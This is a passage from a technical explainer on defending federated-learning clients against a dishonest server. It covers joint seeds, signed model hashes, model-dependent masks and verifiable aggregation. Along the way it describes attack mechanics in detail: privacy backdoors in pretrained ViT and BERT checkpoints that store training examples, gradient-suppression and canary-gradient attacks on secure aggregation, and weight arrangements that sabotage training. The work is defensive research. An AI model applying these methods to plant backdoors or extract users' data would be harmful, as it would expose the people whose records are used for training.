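Exchanging commitments is easy for ten hospitals but not for millions of phones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) notes that clients have no clear way to set up secure channels independent of the server, and that a malicious server could simulate large numbers of devices. A client that contributed its own secret doesn't need to trust the other participants, except not to withhold theirs. A phone that joins later lacks this protection, because the server may have simulated all the participants.

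A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes a fresh random value at regular intervals. The server publishes the specification and names a future beacon value. When that value appears, everyone hashes it together with the specification to get the seed. Phones can check the result without having taken part. The server has to name the exact value in advance because a beacon that publishes every five minutes produces 105,120 values a year, and a server that could pick one afterwards could again select the leakiest model.

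Clients also have to trust the beacon. According to *High-Frequency Financial Data for Public Randomness* (Onofri, Shternshis and colleagues, 2026), clients may want to verify that the service computed the value correctly, that nobody could bias or predict it, and that everyone obtains the same one. The paper presents a beacon based on the price movements of eleven cryptocurrencies. In data for 2025, every five-minute window contained enough randomness for a 256-bit value. A trader could try to influence the value through the last trades in a window. To prevent this, the beacon puts the data through a calculation that takes longer than the window, so the trader learns the effect of a trade too late to use it.

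A less obvious weakness is that two honest observers may record slightly different prices. This happened when an auditor checked a 2009 election in Takoma Park that had used financial data for its audit. A dishonest beacon operator could therefore try many slightly different versions of the data and blame the discrepancy on the data feed.

Participants can rely less on the beacon by combining its value with their own secrets. If they must reveal these secrets before the beacon publishes its value, nobody knows the seed when deciding whether to reveal, so withholding a secret gives no control over the result. A participant could then bias the seed only with the help of the beacon's operator.

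### Getting the same bits on every device

Comparing hashes works only if every device produces exactly the same bits. The same seed can give different numbers in different software libraries, or on a processor and a graphics card. The number format also changes the bits. The weight 0.1 is stored as about 0.09998 in a common 16-bit format and about 0.1000000015 in a 32-bit one. Two models that differ only in this rounding would behave almost identically, but their hashes would not match.

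The specification should name a random number generator that uses only whole numbers, and state the order of the layers and how to store each number. Uniformly distributed weights are the easiest to reproduce. The client takes 24 random bits, divides them by 2²⁴ and scales the result to the range for that layer. Devices that follow the IEEE 754 floating-point standard will get identical results. Gaussian weights normally require logarithms or cosines, whose last digits can vary between libraries, so the specification needs to include its own code or table for them.

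A client can avoid the comparison by training on the weights it generated and ignoring the server's copy. Alternatively, it could compare the two copies weight by weight and accept differences of up to one part in a million. That tolerance allows for rounding but rules out trap weights, which shrink the positive weights by at least about 1%. Generating and hashing the roughly 12 million weights of ResNet-18 should take a phone no more than a second or two.

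The specification has to include the distribution of the initial weights because it affects how much data leaks. When Boenisch and colleagues raised the standard deviation of honest Gaussian weights from 0.01 to 2, the share of CIFAR-10 examples they recovered rose from 22.6% to 25.9%. The biases matter more, since changing them alone can expose most of a batch. A joint seed also keeps the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues out of the initial weights, because those backdoors depend on random numbers that the dishonest party picks.

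### Starting from a pretrained model

A seed cannot reproduce a pretrained model unless the participants repeat its training, and even then the weights would not match exactly. They therefore have to agree on a saved copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and verify its hash. They can use a public checkpoint or one supplied by a client.

If a client supplies the checkpoint, the server cannot choose it, but the other clients have to trust that client, which could be fake or working with the server. The client also risks exposing its own records, because a model trained on them may have memorised some. A public checkpoint avoids this, and every client can download it directly from the publisher. The hash used to check the file must also come from the publisher, because a server that supplies both can make them match. A second paper called *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen et al., 2024) recommends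 that publishers provide such hashes, since attackers could otherwise upload modified copies of well-known models. Models often get a new output layer before fine-tuning, and its random weights still need a joint seed.

A matching hash shows that the client has the agreed file, but that file may be malicious. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed how the supplier of a pretrained model can alter it to store users' training data. The supplier alters the model once, before anyone downloads it, and sees only the final weights after thousands of training steps. An ordinary trap weight would not be enough, because later examples would overwrite the first example it stored.

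Feng and Tramèr therefore designed neurons that capture one example and then switch off. Suppose the example (0.2, 0.8) activates the neuron from the first section, which has weights of (−1, 1) and zero bias. Training subtracts a multiple of the example from the weights and subtracts the multiplier itself from the bias. If the multiplier is 2, the weights become (−1.4, −0.6) and the bias becomes −2. No input with features between 0 and 1 can now activate the neuron, so it receives no further updates. The attacker knows the original values and calculates the changes, which are (−0.4, −1.6) for the weights and −2 for the bias. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives the example, (0.2, 0.8).

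The neuron switches off only if the loss rises steeply with its output. The attacker therefore connects it to the rest of the network with a very large weight, so that any example that activates it pushes the model towards an essentially random class. With C classes, that class is wrong with probability 1 − 1/C, in which case training pushes the neuron's output down. If the class is right, the neuron becomes more active, and later examples overwrite the stored data. The attacker also has to set the bias so that the neuron responds to at least one example in the dataset but rarely to two in the same batch. A wide range of biases usually works, so the attacker needs only a rough idea of the data.

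In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, 64 such neurons captured images, most of them indistinguishable from the originals. Feng and Tramèr also used the attack on two widely used transformers, recovering recognisable greyscale photographs from ViT, a vision model, and nearly perfect copies of questions from BERT, a language model. The backdoors reduced the models' accuracy, and neurons that fail to switch off can ruin a transformer's training. The published results come from runs where this did not happen. With a simpler backdoor, even an attacker who could only query the final model could tell with certainty whether a particular record was in the training data.

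Feng and Tramèr did not study federated learning, where averaging the clients' updates could prevent a neuron from switching off. But a federated server has an advantage over their attacker because it sees updates throughout training. A dishonest operator could publish a backdoored checkpoint under another name and later propose it as the starting point, and every client's hash check would pass. Clients are safer with a widely used checkpoint that predates the project. They can still inspect its weights, which might reveal the blocks of zeros and unusually large weights that the transformer backdoors contain.

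Feng and Tramèr left low-rank adaptation to future work. In that setting, the *MineGrad* attack poisons both the frozen weights and the starting values of the added modules. Clients therefore need to fix both, even though they train only the modules.

### Initial weights that spoil training

Older research examines initial weights that ruin the model rather than expose data. The operator would rarely want this, but a rogue employee or an intruder might. *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (Grosse, Trost and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can ruin a model just by rearranging ordinary random weights.

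Suppose a layer receives the inputs (0.5, 0.5), and the attacker gives all the negative weights to one neuron, (−0.4, −0.2), and all the positive ones to another, (0.3, 0.5). After ReLU, their outputs are 0 and 0.4. In the next layer, the attacker applies positive weights to the first neuron's output and negative weights to the second's. Every neuron in that layer then outputs zero for any positive inputs, so no gradient flows back and the model cannot learn.

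A model that learns nothing would arouse suspicion, so Grosse and colleagues left a few neurons active. The attack then reduced accuracy from over 98% to about 50% on MNIST, from over 90% to just above 50% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and from 65% to about 50% on CIFAR-10. It needs careful adjustment, because 10 to 12 active neurons were enough for normal accuracy on the first two datasets. Grosse and colleagues also looked at 115 questions on programming forums about failing networks, and only four had answers that might have led the user to the cause.

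Rearranging the weights does not change their histogram, but a client that examined each neuron separately would notice that some have only negative weights. A joint seed prevents the attack because it fixes the position of every weight. It also prevents a slower method used in *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024), which first trains the network on randomly labelled images. The longer this phase lasted, the more errors the network made after normal training.

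Honestly generated random weights occasionally train badly, and the participants may then want another set. If the server could request a new seed whenever it was dissatisfied, it could again try seeds until one produced the weights it wanted. The participants can avoid this by deriving a small number of alternative sets, say five, from the joint seed at the start.

### After the first round

Verified initial weights still leak some data, as any honestly generated weights do. The check also applies only to the model that starts training, so the server can still manipulate a later one. If the server says it has restarted training, clients can insist on a new joint seed. But a client that joins in round 40 expects trained weights, and it cannot determine by regenerating the initial weights whether the changes made since the start of training came from other clients' updates.

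## Checking that every client received the same model

A client that can't recompute the weights can still check whether every other client in the round received the same ones. This check matters most when clients rely on secure aggregation, because a server can remove that protection completely by sending different weights to different clients.

### How different models defeat secure aggregation

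Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. Its security proofs treat these updates as fixed inputs, but in federated learning each client computes its update from weights that the server chose. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese exploit this gap in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*. In their gradient suppression attack, the server sends the honest model to one target client and gives all other clients weights that produce a gradient of zero, so the sum equals the target's update.

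The server can easily produce zero gradients in a network with ReLU by setting a layer's weights to zero and its biases to zero or below. The value entering each of that layer's ReLUs is then zero or negative for any input, so no gradient reaches the layer's parameters. In a plain network, the server only has to do this to the first layer and keep the later biases at or below zero. In a network with normalization layers, it can set their scale and shift parameters to zero instead. The last layer's biases still receive a gradient because no ReLU follows them. In a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, these biases are 1,000 of about 25 million parameters, and the server can reconstruct images without their gradients.

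The attack also works under FedAvg. Zero gradients leave a client's weights unchanged, so every client except the target returns the weights the server sent. With n clients, the server subtracts n − 1 copies of those weights from the sum to get the target's trained model.

Gradient suppression needs no data resembling the clients', and it works equally well with three clients or a million. Trap weights recover much less data when secure aggregation averages many batches. A server can avoid this loss by sending trap weights to the target and suppressing the other clients' updates. If every client adds noise to its update, the noise still makes the recovered data less accurate, but the server can tell which client the data came from.

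The target can't detect gradient suppression if it receives an honest model. The other clients can detect it, because honest training almost never produces an all-zero gradient. To avoid detection, the server can send the other clients a well-trained model, whose gradients are small, and send the target an untrained one, whose gradient dominates the sum. The sum is then a noisy copy of the target's update.

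### Canary gradients

Pasquini and colleagues also describe the canary gradient attack, which is much harder to notice. The server can learn whether the target's batch contains a particular record by reading the gradient of only two parameters.

The two parameters are the scale and shift of one channel in the network's last normalization layer. The server trains the target's copy of the model so that this channel activates only when the batch includes the record. In every other client's copy, the server sets both parameters to zero, which guarantees that their gradients are zero. Only the target can therefore contribute to the summed gradients for these parameters, and a nonzero sum means that the record is probably in the target's batch.

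Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-20 with three datasets of small photographs. The attack was about 99% accurate for batches of up to 128 and stayed above 96% in the worst configuration. It never missed a record that was present, and its errors were false positives caused by similar-looking images. A server can also deliberately train the channel to respond to a range of similar images, such as photographs of any red car.

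Clients who receive the two zero parameters are unlikely to notice them. Many gradients are zero in ordinary training too, and their share grows as training continues. Losing one channel also barely affects the model's accuracy.

### Leaving the round or comparing models

The simplest defence against gradient suppression is for clients to leave the round if their gradient is zero. That leaves only the target, and secure aggregation does not release a sum when too few clients take part. This defence needs no extra communication, but it fails against canary gradients. It would probably also fail when the other clients receive a well-trained model, because their gradients are small but not zero.

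A more general defence is for clients to compare their models, as *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, recommends. Each client hashes the model it received, signs the hash and sends it to the others, then returns an update only if all the hashes match. The signatures are needed because clients normally communicate only through the server, which could otherwise replace each hash with the one the recipient expects.

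The signature should also cover the round number. Otherwise, the server could send every client an honest model in round 7 and collect their signatures. In round 8, it could send the same model and the old signatures to a target client, and send the other clients weights that suppress their gradients.

Signatures are commonly 64 bytes each, so a client in a round of 1,000 clients receives only about 64 kilobytes of them. The main drawback is the additional round of communication, because everyone has to wait for slow phones and some will drop out. Secure aggregation often begins with a set-up phase in which clients exchange keys, and they can send the signed hashes in the same messages. But some protocols skip this phase in most rounds, and comparing the hashes then requires a separate exchange.

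In *RLSA-PFL* (Sultan, Bo and colleagues, 2025), clients check their model using values relayed by several intermediate servers, which cloud companies could run. For each new model M, the central server picks a random key k. Through the intermediate servers, it sends clients H(M) + k, where H is a hash function, and an authentication code, a short value computed from M and k. Each client subtracts the hash of its own model from the first value to get k, then recomputes the code. If its model differs from M, it gets the wrong key and the codes do not match.

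One honest intermediate server is enough, because it gives every client the same two values. With ten intermediate servers and a model of 50,000 weights, a client needed about 3.8 milliseconds for the check. But each client also uploads a full-length masked update to every intermediate server as well as to the central one, so with ten intermediate servers it uploads about eleven times as much data. The published protocol runs the check only after combining the updates, and only for clients who contributed to that round. It would need an extension to cover the initial model and clients who join later.

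### Masks that depend on the model

Clients can avoid a separate comparison by making secure aggregation fail whenever their models differ. Normally, each pair of clients shares a secret s, which a generator G expands into a mask as long as the update. One client adds the mask and the other subtracts it. Three clients with updates x₁, x₂ and x₃ send

y₁ = x₁ + G(s₁₂) + G(s₁₃)

y₂ = x₂ − G(s₁₂) + G(s₂₃)

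y₃ = x₃ − G(s₁₃) − G(s₂₃)

Each mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, whatever models the clients received. Pasquini and colleagues propose replacing G with a function F that also depends on the received model:

y₁ = x₁ + F(s₁₂, M₁) + F(s₁₃, M₁)

y₂ = x₂ − F(s₁₂, M₂) + F(s₂₃, M₂)

y₃ = x₃ − F(s₁₃, M₃) − F(s₂₃, M₃)

If all three models are the same, the masks cancel as before. Suppose instead that client 1 receives M and the other two receive M′. The mask that clients 2 and 3 share still cancels, but client 1's masks do not:

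y₁ + y₂ + y₃ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + [F(s₁₂, M) − F(s₁₂, M′)] + [F(s₁₃, M) − F(s₁₃, M′)]

The server has both models but not the secrets s₁₂ and s₁₃, so it cannot calculate the terms in brackets or distinguish them from random numbers.

Suppose each update is a single number and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 100. The masks for M are 31 for clients 1 and 2, 47 for clients 1 and 3, and 17 for clients 2 and 3. The masks for M′, in the same order, are 82, 9 and 50. Ordinary masks do not depend on the model, so they would be 31, 47 and 17 for both models.

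| Case | Updates | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Sum the server sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone receives M | 5, 8, 3 | 83 | 94 | 39 | 16 |
| Gradient suppression, ordinary masks | 5, 0, 0 | 83 | 86 | 36 | 5 |
| Gradient suppression, model-dependent masks | 5, 0, 0 | 83 | 68 | 41 | 92 |

With ordinary masks, the server gets client 1's update, 5. With model-dependent masks, it gets 92, which tells it nothing about the update.

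This defence adds no communication, but clients do not learn that an attack took place, as they would with signed hashes. The server gets a useless sum and can try again in the next round, or blame a technical fault. The round is also lost if one client's copy differs by a single bit because of a transmission error or different rounding. The server therefore has to send every client exactly the same file, and clients have to hash it before converting it to another number format.

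### Flamingo and the directory of keys

*Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) adopts model-dependent masks to protect against model inconsistency. It is a secure aggregation system designed for 100,000 to 10 million clients, of whom 50 to 5,000 take part in each round. Earlier protocols repeat their set-up phase in every round, but Flamingo needs it only once. Each pair of clients keeps a long-term secret and derives a new seed from it for every round. Each client then appends the hash of the model it received to this seed and expands the result into a mask. This requires no extra messages, whereas signed hashes would need a separate exchange because most rounds have no set-up phase. *λ-SecAgg* (2023), another secure aggregation protocol, includes the same measure.

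In a large round, a client shares masks with only some of the others, its neighbours. If the server could divide the clients into two groups so that no client had a neighbour in the other group, it could send each group a different model and all the masks would still cancel. Flamingo chooses each client's neighbours at random, and chooses enough of them that the honest clients almost certainly remain connected even after some drop out. If the server then sends different models to two groups of honest clients, at least one pair of neighbours receives different models, and their masks don't cancel.

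Flamingo must also let the server remove the masks of clients that drop out. A dishonest server could try to abuse this by declaring every client except the target offline. To prevent this, a small group of randomly chosen clients jointly holds the key needed to recover those masks. These clients compare the server's lists of online and offline clients, and refuse to help if the lists conflict or too few clients are online.

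Signed hashes and model-dependent masks both need a trustworthy directory of the clients' public keys, which clients use to verify signatures and agree on shared secrets. If the server can substitute its own keys, it can forge the signatures or learn the secrets and calculate the masks. The directory must also keep out fake clients, since a server that controls every client but one can subtract the fake clients' updates from the sum to recover the remaining client's update. Secure aggregation against a malicious server already relies on such a directory, so neither defence adds a new assumption.

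Such a directory, like a joint seed, is much easier to set up for ten hospitals than for millions of phones. Ma and colleagues suggest a key transparency system such as CONIKS, which lets people detect whether the directory's operator shows different keys to different users. Clients still depend on everyone seeing the same information, but a list of keys changes much less often than a model. Key transparency does not show that each key belongs to a real person, so someone still has to control who can register.

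### Why asynchronous training is harder

All these checks assume that clients in a round should have the same model, but in asynchronous training they often should have different ones, because the server combines updates as they arrive instead of waiting for slow clients. *Secure Aggregation for Buffered Asynchronous Federated Learning* (So et al., 2021) studies a version in which the server collects a fixed number of updates before changing the model. One update might come from a phone that downloaded the model in round 7 and another from a phone that did so in round 10. An earlier system of this kind was 3.8 times as fast as ordinary synchronous training.

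Ordinary pairwise masks don't cancel here, because each pair derives its mask for a particular round, so So and colleagues have each client choose its own mask and send encoded pieces of it to the other clients. When the server has enough updates, each client adds up the pieces it holds of the masks on those updates and sends the server the total. The server can then calculate the sum of the masks, but no single mask, and subtract that sum from the sum of the masked updates. This works for any mixture of model versions, so it doesn't protect against model inconsistency. In their threat model, the server follows the protocol.

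In asynchronous training, a public list with one hash per model version would help only a little. The server could publish weights that suppress gradients as version 10, send them to most clients, and leave the target with the honest version 9. Every client would find its model's hash on the list. Clients could refuse to have their updates combined with updates from other versions, but they would then lose much of the speed gained by training asynchronously. Pasquini and colleagues consider an efficient solution an open problem.

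### NOMAI: comparing weights that clients cannot see

Companies sometimes want to keep their models' weights secret, because the weights are valuable and clients could misuse them. *NOMAI* (Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) presents a system that lets clients train a model without seeing its weights and still check that the server has used the same weights throughout.

NOMAI relies on secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces called shares. A large enough group of people can rebuild the number from their shares, but a smaller group learns nothing about it. NOMAI randomly assigns some clients to committees. Each client splits its data among the members of one committee, and the server splits the weights among the members of every committee. The committees calculate the gradients directly on the shares, and the server receives only the total.

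A dishonest server could still send different weights to different committees. To detect this, each committee sends its weights to a main committee before training, as freshly randomised shares. The main committee subtracts the first committee's weights from each of the others', multiplies each difference by a public random number, and adds the results. It then tests whether the total is zero, without revealing the weights.

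Suppose three committees hold the values 4, 9 and −1 for the same weight. The differences from the first committee's value are 5 and −5, which add up to zero even though the values don't match. With random multipliers of 3 and 7, the total is 15 − 35 = −20, and the clients stop because it isn't zero. NOMAI's calculations use a range of about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ possible values, so different weights have a negligible chance of passing.

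The weight check is part of the version of NOMAI that protects against participants who break the protocol. One training step on MNIST took each client less than 700 milliseconds of computation in that version, and less than 350 milliseconds in the simpler version, which assumes that everyone follows the protocol. Both tests used a neural network with only about 500 parameters, with 1% of clients corrupted. They ran on a 12-core Intel Xeon processor and a local network, and a phone would probably take longer.

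Each step takes longer when the model is larger or more clients are corrupt. With a million clients and the full protections, a network of about a million parameters took 5.2 seconds per step, and each machine needed 472 megabytes of bandwidth. If more clients are corrupt, the committees have to be larger. In the simpler version with 100,000 clients, the time for the small MNIST network rose from 0.28 seconds with 1% of clients corrupt to 1.3 seconds with 10% and 11.7 seconds with 25%.

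### Secret weights and client inspection

NOMAI hides the model's weights from clients, which prevents them from checking the model themselves. A client can't look for copying filters or paired neurons, run the model on its own data to measure losses or gradient norms, or compare the model with the last one it received. With NOMAI, clients can be sure that the server has sent the same weights to every committee, but not that these weights are harmless.

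Secure aggregation within NOMAI reduces the risk, because the server sees only a gradient summed over many clients, but does not eliminate it. An attack such as the two-neuron imprint module can recover a photograph even from a very large average. NOMAI replaces ReLU with a polynomial, which has no flat region, so attacks that rely on inactive neurons would need changes to work on it. Nobody seems to have tested whether such adapted attacks would work.

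The committees could perhaps inspect the weights for the clients. In the version with full protections, they already calculate each client's gradient in the form of shares and check that it is not too large, which protects the server against bad data. They could use similar calculations to test whether one client's gradient dominates the total, and reveal only whether the model passes. This would protect the clients without exposing the weights, but it would take more time, and the tests would miss the same attacks as when clients run them on visible weights.

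### When everyone receives the same manipulated model

These comparisons do not stop a server from sending the same manipulated model to everyone. Trap weights and imprint modules work without model inconsistency, and Garov and colleagues designed a version of SEER for secure aggregation. A canary gradient also works in a weaker form. If every client receives the model with the trained channel, the server can infer from a nonzero gradient that someone in the round has the record, but not who.

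Requiring the server to send every client the same model still makes an attack riskier. Suppose 1% of clients inspect the weights carefully, and 500 randomly chosen clients take part in a round. A server that can send manipulated weights to one random client has a 1% chance of choosing an inspector. If it must send the same weights to all 500, the chance that at least one inspector receives them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%.

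A university or regulator could also act as an inspector by enrolling a few devices, examining each model they receive, and publishing its hash with the result, much as outsiders can examine server code listed in a public log. A phone that cannot run the tests could then compare the published hash with its own model's hash. A finding about the weights, such as a filter that copies the image, applies to every client with the same hash. Results from tests on private data are less transferable, because a model that looks harmless on one hospital's scans may single out an image at another.

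Clients also need the inspector's result before they send their updates. Otherwise, a warning protects only later rounds, though the prospect of exposure may deter an operator with a reputation to lose. Waiting for the result would slow every round, and training would stop if the inspector went offline. If 500 clients each run a test with a false positive rate of 1%, an honest model will trigger five false alarms on average, so a single alarm should not stop the round.

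## Proving that each round's model follows from the last

A server can send every client the same model and still manipulate it. Clients could rule this out if they knew that the new weights came from the previous weights and the clients' updates. An audit only has to check the server's small part of the training in each round. Clients do most of the computation when they compute gradients on their data, and the server then adds up the updates, takes a training step and broadcasts the result.

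### Why a chain of checks would be enough

Under FedSGD, the new weights depend only on the old weights, the clients' average gradient and the step size η. Once the participants have agreed on η, only one value for the new weights is possible, so a server that sends any other value has departed from the protocol. For example, if a weight is 0.50, the step size is 0.1 and two clients return gradients of 0.2 and 0.4 for it, the next value is 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.47.

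Now suppose the clients have verified the initial weights, for example with a joint seed. The first round's updates then determine w₁, the second round's determine w₂, and so on. A server that inserts trap weights in round 40 breaks the chain there, so it never gets to choose a model freely. The argument depends on several conditions:

- The participants fix the step size, the optimizer and each client's share of the average before training starts.
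- Each sum contains every update that clients sent in that round, exactly once, and nothing else.
- The updates come from real clients who trained on real data.
- All clients check the same chain of models.
- Each client completes the check before it trains on the new weights.

Much of the research on this subject aims to protect the quality of the model. A late check is often enough for that, because the participants can discard a bad model. A client worried about its data needs the check before it sends an update, because the update itself may expose the data.

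*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* points out that verifying the sum is useless if only the server applies it to the parameters. Clients have to compute the new weights themselves, or the proof has to cover that step too.

### Hashes that combine like the updates

A client could check the sum by downloading everyone's updates and adding them up. With 1,000 clients and ResNet-18, each client would download about 45 gigabytes per round and see the others' updates. Verifiable aggregation replaces the updates in this check with short values that clients can combine.

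One such value is a homomorphic hash. To hash an update that is a single number, a client raises 5 to that power and keeps the remainder after division by 23. The hash of 2 is 2, because 5² = 25, and the hash of 3 is 10, because 5³ = 125. Multiplying the two hashes gives 20, which is also the hash of 5, because 5⁵ = 3,125 leaves a remainder of 20. A client that knows only the hashes can therefore check that the updates add up to 5. If the server claims that the sum is 6, the client computes a hash of 8 and rejects the claim.

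For an update with many numbers, the hash raises a different base to the power of each number, multiplies the results and takes the remainder. With bases 5 and 7 and division by 23, the update (2, 1) has the hash 14 and (3, 4) has the hash 21. The product of these hashes leaves a remainder of 18, which is the hash of the sum of the updates, (5, 5). The hash is a single number no matter how many weights the model has.

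The method is secure only if the server cannot find a different sum with the same hash. In this small example it can, because 5¹⁹ leaves a remainder of 7. Adding 19 to the first number and subtracting 1 from the second therefore leaves the hash unchanged, so (24, 4) also has the hash 18. Real systems use groups so large that nobody knows how to find such relations in a reasonable time. But whoever chooses the bases could pick ones with a relation they already know, so the participants should derive the bases from public randomness.

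*VerifyNet* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2020) presented the first scheme that let clients check the sum of their updates while keeping those updates private. The server returns a proof with each result, and the scheme tolerates clients that drop out. Korneev and Ramon (2024) calculate in *SoK*, a survey of verifiable federated learning, that VerifyNet's extra traffic grows with the size of the model. *VeriFL* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used homomorphic hashes so that the extra traffic grows only with the number of clients.

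In *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in “VeriFL”*, Guo (2022) explains and repairs a flaw in the original VeriFL. The same update always has the same hash, so anyone who guesses an update can confirm the guess. A server that suspects a client of training on a particular record could compute the gradient for that record, hash it and compare the result with the client's hash. In the repaired version, clients hash their updates only after adding secret masks. They remove the masks from the total once the server has published it.

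VeriFL can also save computation by checking many rounds at once. The client multiplies each round's result by a random number, adds up the products and checks a single hash. LightVeriFL, a later system that *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026) describes, uses a similar batch check. Batch checking is unsuitable for a client that fears manipulated weights, because a client that checks every ten rounds may train on such weights nine times before it finds out.

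Some schemes instead check the clients' signatures on their updates. Korneev and Ramon warn that a server can pass this check by reusing signed updates from earlier rounds, so the signatures also need to cover the round number.

### Secret tags and a second server

A faster method relies on a secret that clients share. In *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (Zhou, 2026), all clients derive the same list of random multipliers, with one multiplier per weight and a new list each round. Each client multiplies every entry of its update by the matching multiplier and adds up the products to get a single number, the tag.

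With multipliers of 3 and 5, the update (2, 1) has the tag 11 and (3, 4) has the tag 29. The tags add up to 40, which is also the tag of the correct sum, (5, 5). A server that doesn't know the multipliers can only guess which other sums would pass. In Zhou's implementation, a forgery succeeds with a probability of about one in 2⁶⁰.

The scheme divides the work between two servers, which should belong to organisations that have no reason to collude. Neither server sees the clients' updates or their sum, and each supplies information that clients use to check the other. Verification starts with the first model, because clients generate its random weights from two seeds, one from each server. Clients can drop out at any time, and a new client can verify the current model as soon as it receives its keys.

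With 1,000 clients and 20,000 weights, each client needed 18 milliseconds of computation per round, and the tag added eight bytes of data. Making and checking tags took about 70 milliseconds for 80,000 weights. This time grows in proportion to the number of weights, so doing this for ResNet-18 would take roughly ten seconds on the same server processor and longer on a phone.

This check is weak because every client knows the multipliers. A single fake client can pass them to one of the servers, which can then add 5 to the first number of the sum and subtract 3 from the second. The result, (10, 2), still has the tag 40. Zhou excludes this case and promises only privacy, not verification, if a server colludes with a client. But a server willing to manipulate weights may well register a fake client too.

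*SealAgg* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves all the checking to three servers, so clients can disconnect as soon as they upload their updates. This suits phones, but clients have to trust the servers' result.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of the sum

A zero-knowledge proof lets others verify that a computation is correct without revealing anything else about its inputs. It doesn't require a secret that a fake client could leak. *zkFL* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses one to prove that each round's sum is correct.

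Each client first commits to its update. The commitment works like the two-number hash above, but with a random number as the second number, so two commitments to the same update look different. For example, an update of 2 gives 14 with the random number 1 and 18 with the random number 4. The client signs its commitments and sends them to the server along with the update and the random numbers. The server then proves that the commitments contain the updates it used, that it added these correctly, and that each commitment carries a client's signature. The server cannot leave out, replace or insert an update without invalidating the proof.

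To protect against manipulated weights, the proof has to be about the model that the client actually receives. In the published steps, the client checks the proof and then trains on the new model, but the steps do not include a check that this model matches the commitment to the sum, so a server could send a valid proof with manipulated weights. In principle, the server could fix this by also sending the sum of the random numbers, which would let the client recompute the commitment from the weights it received and compare the two. Doing this separately for every weight would take about as long as creating the commitments.

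Clients took a long time to commit to an update, 10 to 20 minutes for ResNet-18 and 25 to 45 minutes for ResNet-34. The table compares zkFL's largest image model with Zhou's method.

| | Secret tags (Zhou) | Zero-knowledge proof (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 80,000 | 23.5 million (ResNet-50) |
| Clients in the experiments | 1,000 | up to 32 |
| Server's extra work per round | 0.08 seconds | 55 minutes for the proof |
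| Client's check per round | 0.04 seconds | about 27 minutes |
| Extra data per client | 8 bytes | about 980 megabytes |
| Does the server see single updates? | no | yes |

Generating and checking the proofs for ResNet-50 would take almost six days over 100 rounds. Wang and colleagues describe the traffic as about three times the normal amount, but they count roughly 21 bytes per weight for an ordinary update. At the usual four bytes per weight, an ordinary update is 94 megabytes and the increase is more than elevenfold.

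The last row of the table matters more for privacy. To prove the sum of the updates, the server must see each client's update separately, without secure aggregation. Individual updates leak data even when the weights are not malicious, so a client could lose more privacy than it gains. Wang and colleagues leave to future work the attacks that reconstruct data from updates.

The same limitation applies to *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), which proves a more complicated step. The server discards updates that point in an unusual direction, averages the rest, and proves that it did both correctly without revealing which updates it discarded. The paper reports that generating and verifying the proofs takes minutes, and that the method reduces accuracy by less than four percentage points on average when some clients send harmful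 updates.

### Optimizers, dropouts and other complications

Many servers use an optimizer that remembers earlier rounds. With momentum, for example, the server keeps a running total m of past gradients and applies that instead of the latest average:

mₜ₊₁ = 0.9 mₜ + G  and  wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η mₜ₊₁

Suppose a weight is 0.50, the average gradient G is 0.3, the step size is 0.1 and m is 0.2. The next weight is 0.452. If the server can claim that m is −10, the next weight is 1.37, even though the server used the correct gradients. The chain therefore has to include m, starting from zero. Clients can update m themselves if they know every sum, but they then have to store another set of numbers as large as the model. Adam, a common optimizer, also needs division and square roots, which are awkward to prove. Lesaignoux and colleagues handle division by proving that the result multiplied by the divisor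 differs from the number being divided by no more than rounding would cause. The same approach should work for square roots.

Dropouts give the server some choice over which updates go into the sum. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2026) note in *FOVA* that nobody can distinguish a client that lost its connection from one that the server ignored, so a protocol that tolerates dropouts can give only a weaker guarantee. A server that receives 500 updates and may ignore ten has about 2.5 × 10²⁰ possible sums. Each sum still combines only real updates, which limits the harm. Under secure aggregation the server cannot compare the sums before choosing, but in zkFL it can, because it sees every update. Lesaignoux and colleagues have clients post signed commitments on a public board that nobody can alter. Everything posted before the deadline counts, so the server cannot pretend that a client was absent.

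Some servers add random noise to the sum to protect privacy. A server that can choose the noise can choose the model, because it can pass off any change to the correct model as noise. The server could commit to a secret seed before the round, combine it with randomness from the clients and prove that it generated the noise from the result. This keeps the noise secret without letting the server choose it. Korneev and Ramon mention that zero-knowledge proofs can cover the correctness of the noise, though this makes the proof larger.

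Adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum, and proofs about such numbers are very slow. Verifiable schemes therefore convert updates to whole numbers, for example by multiplying by 2⁴⁰ and rounding, which makes the sum exact in any order. These numbers wrap around when they get too large, just as 27 and 5 have the same hash in the example with powers of 5. A dishonest client could exploit this by sending an enormous update unless the protocol limits the size of every value.

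A client selected in round 40 has missed the proofs for the first 39 rounds. For ResNet-50, checking them all at zkFL's speed would take more than 17 hours. Wang and colleagues offer a version in which the computers that maintain a blockchain check each proof and record a hash of the committed result. The client then needs to read only the latest entry, but each round has to wait about 15 minutes on Ethereum, or an hour on Bitcoin, for its entry to become final. They also suggest recursive proofs, each of which would cover the current round and confirm that the previous proof was valid, so a client could verify the whole history by checking only the latest proof.

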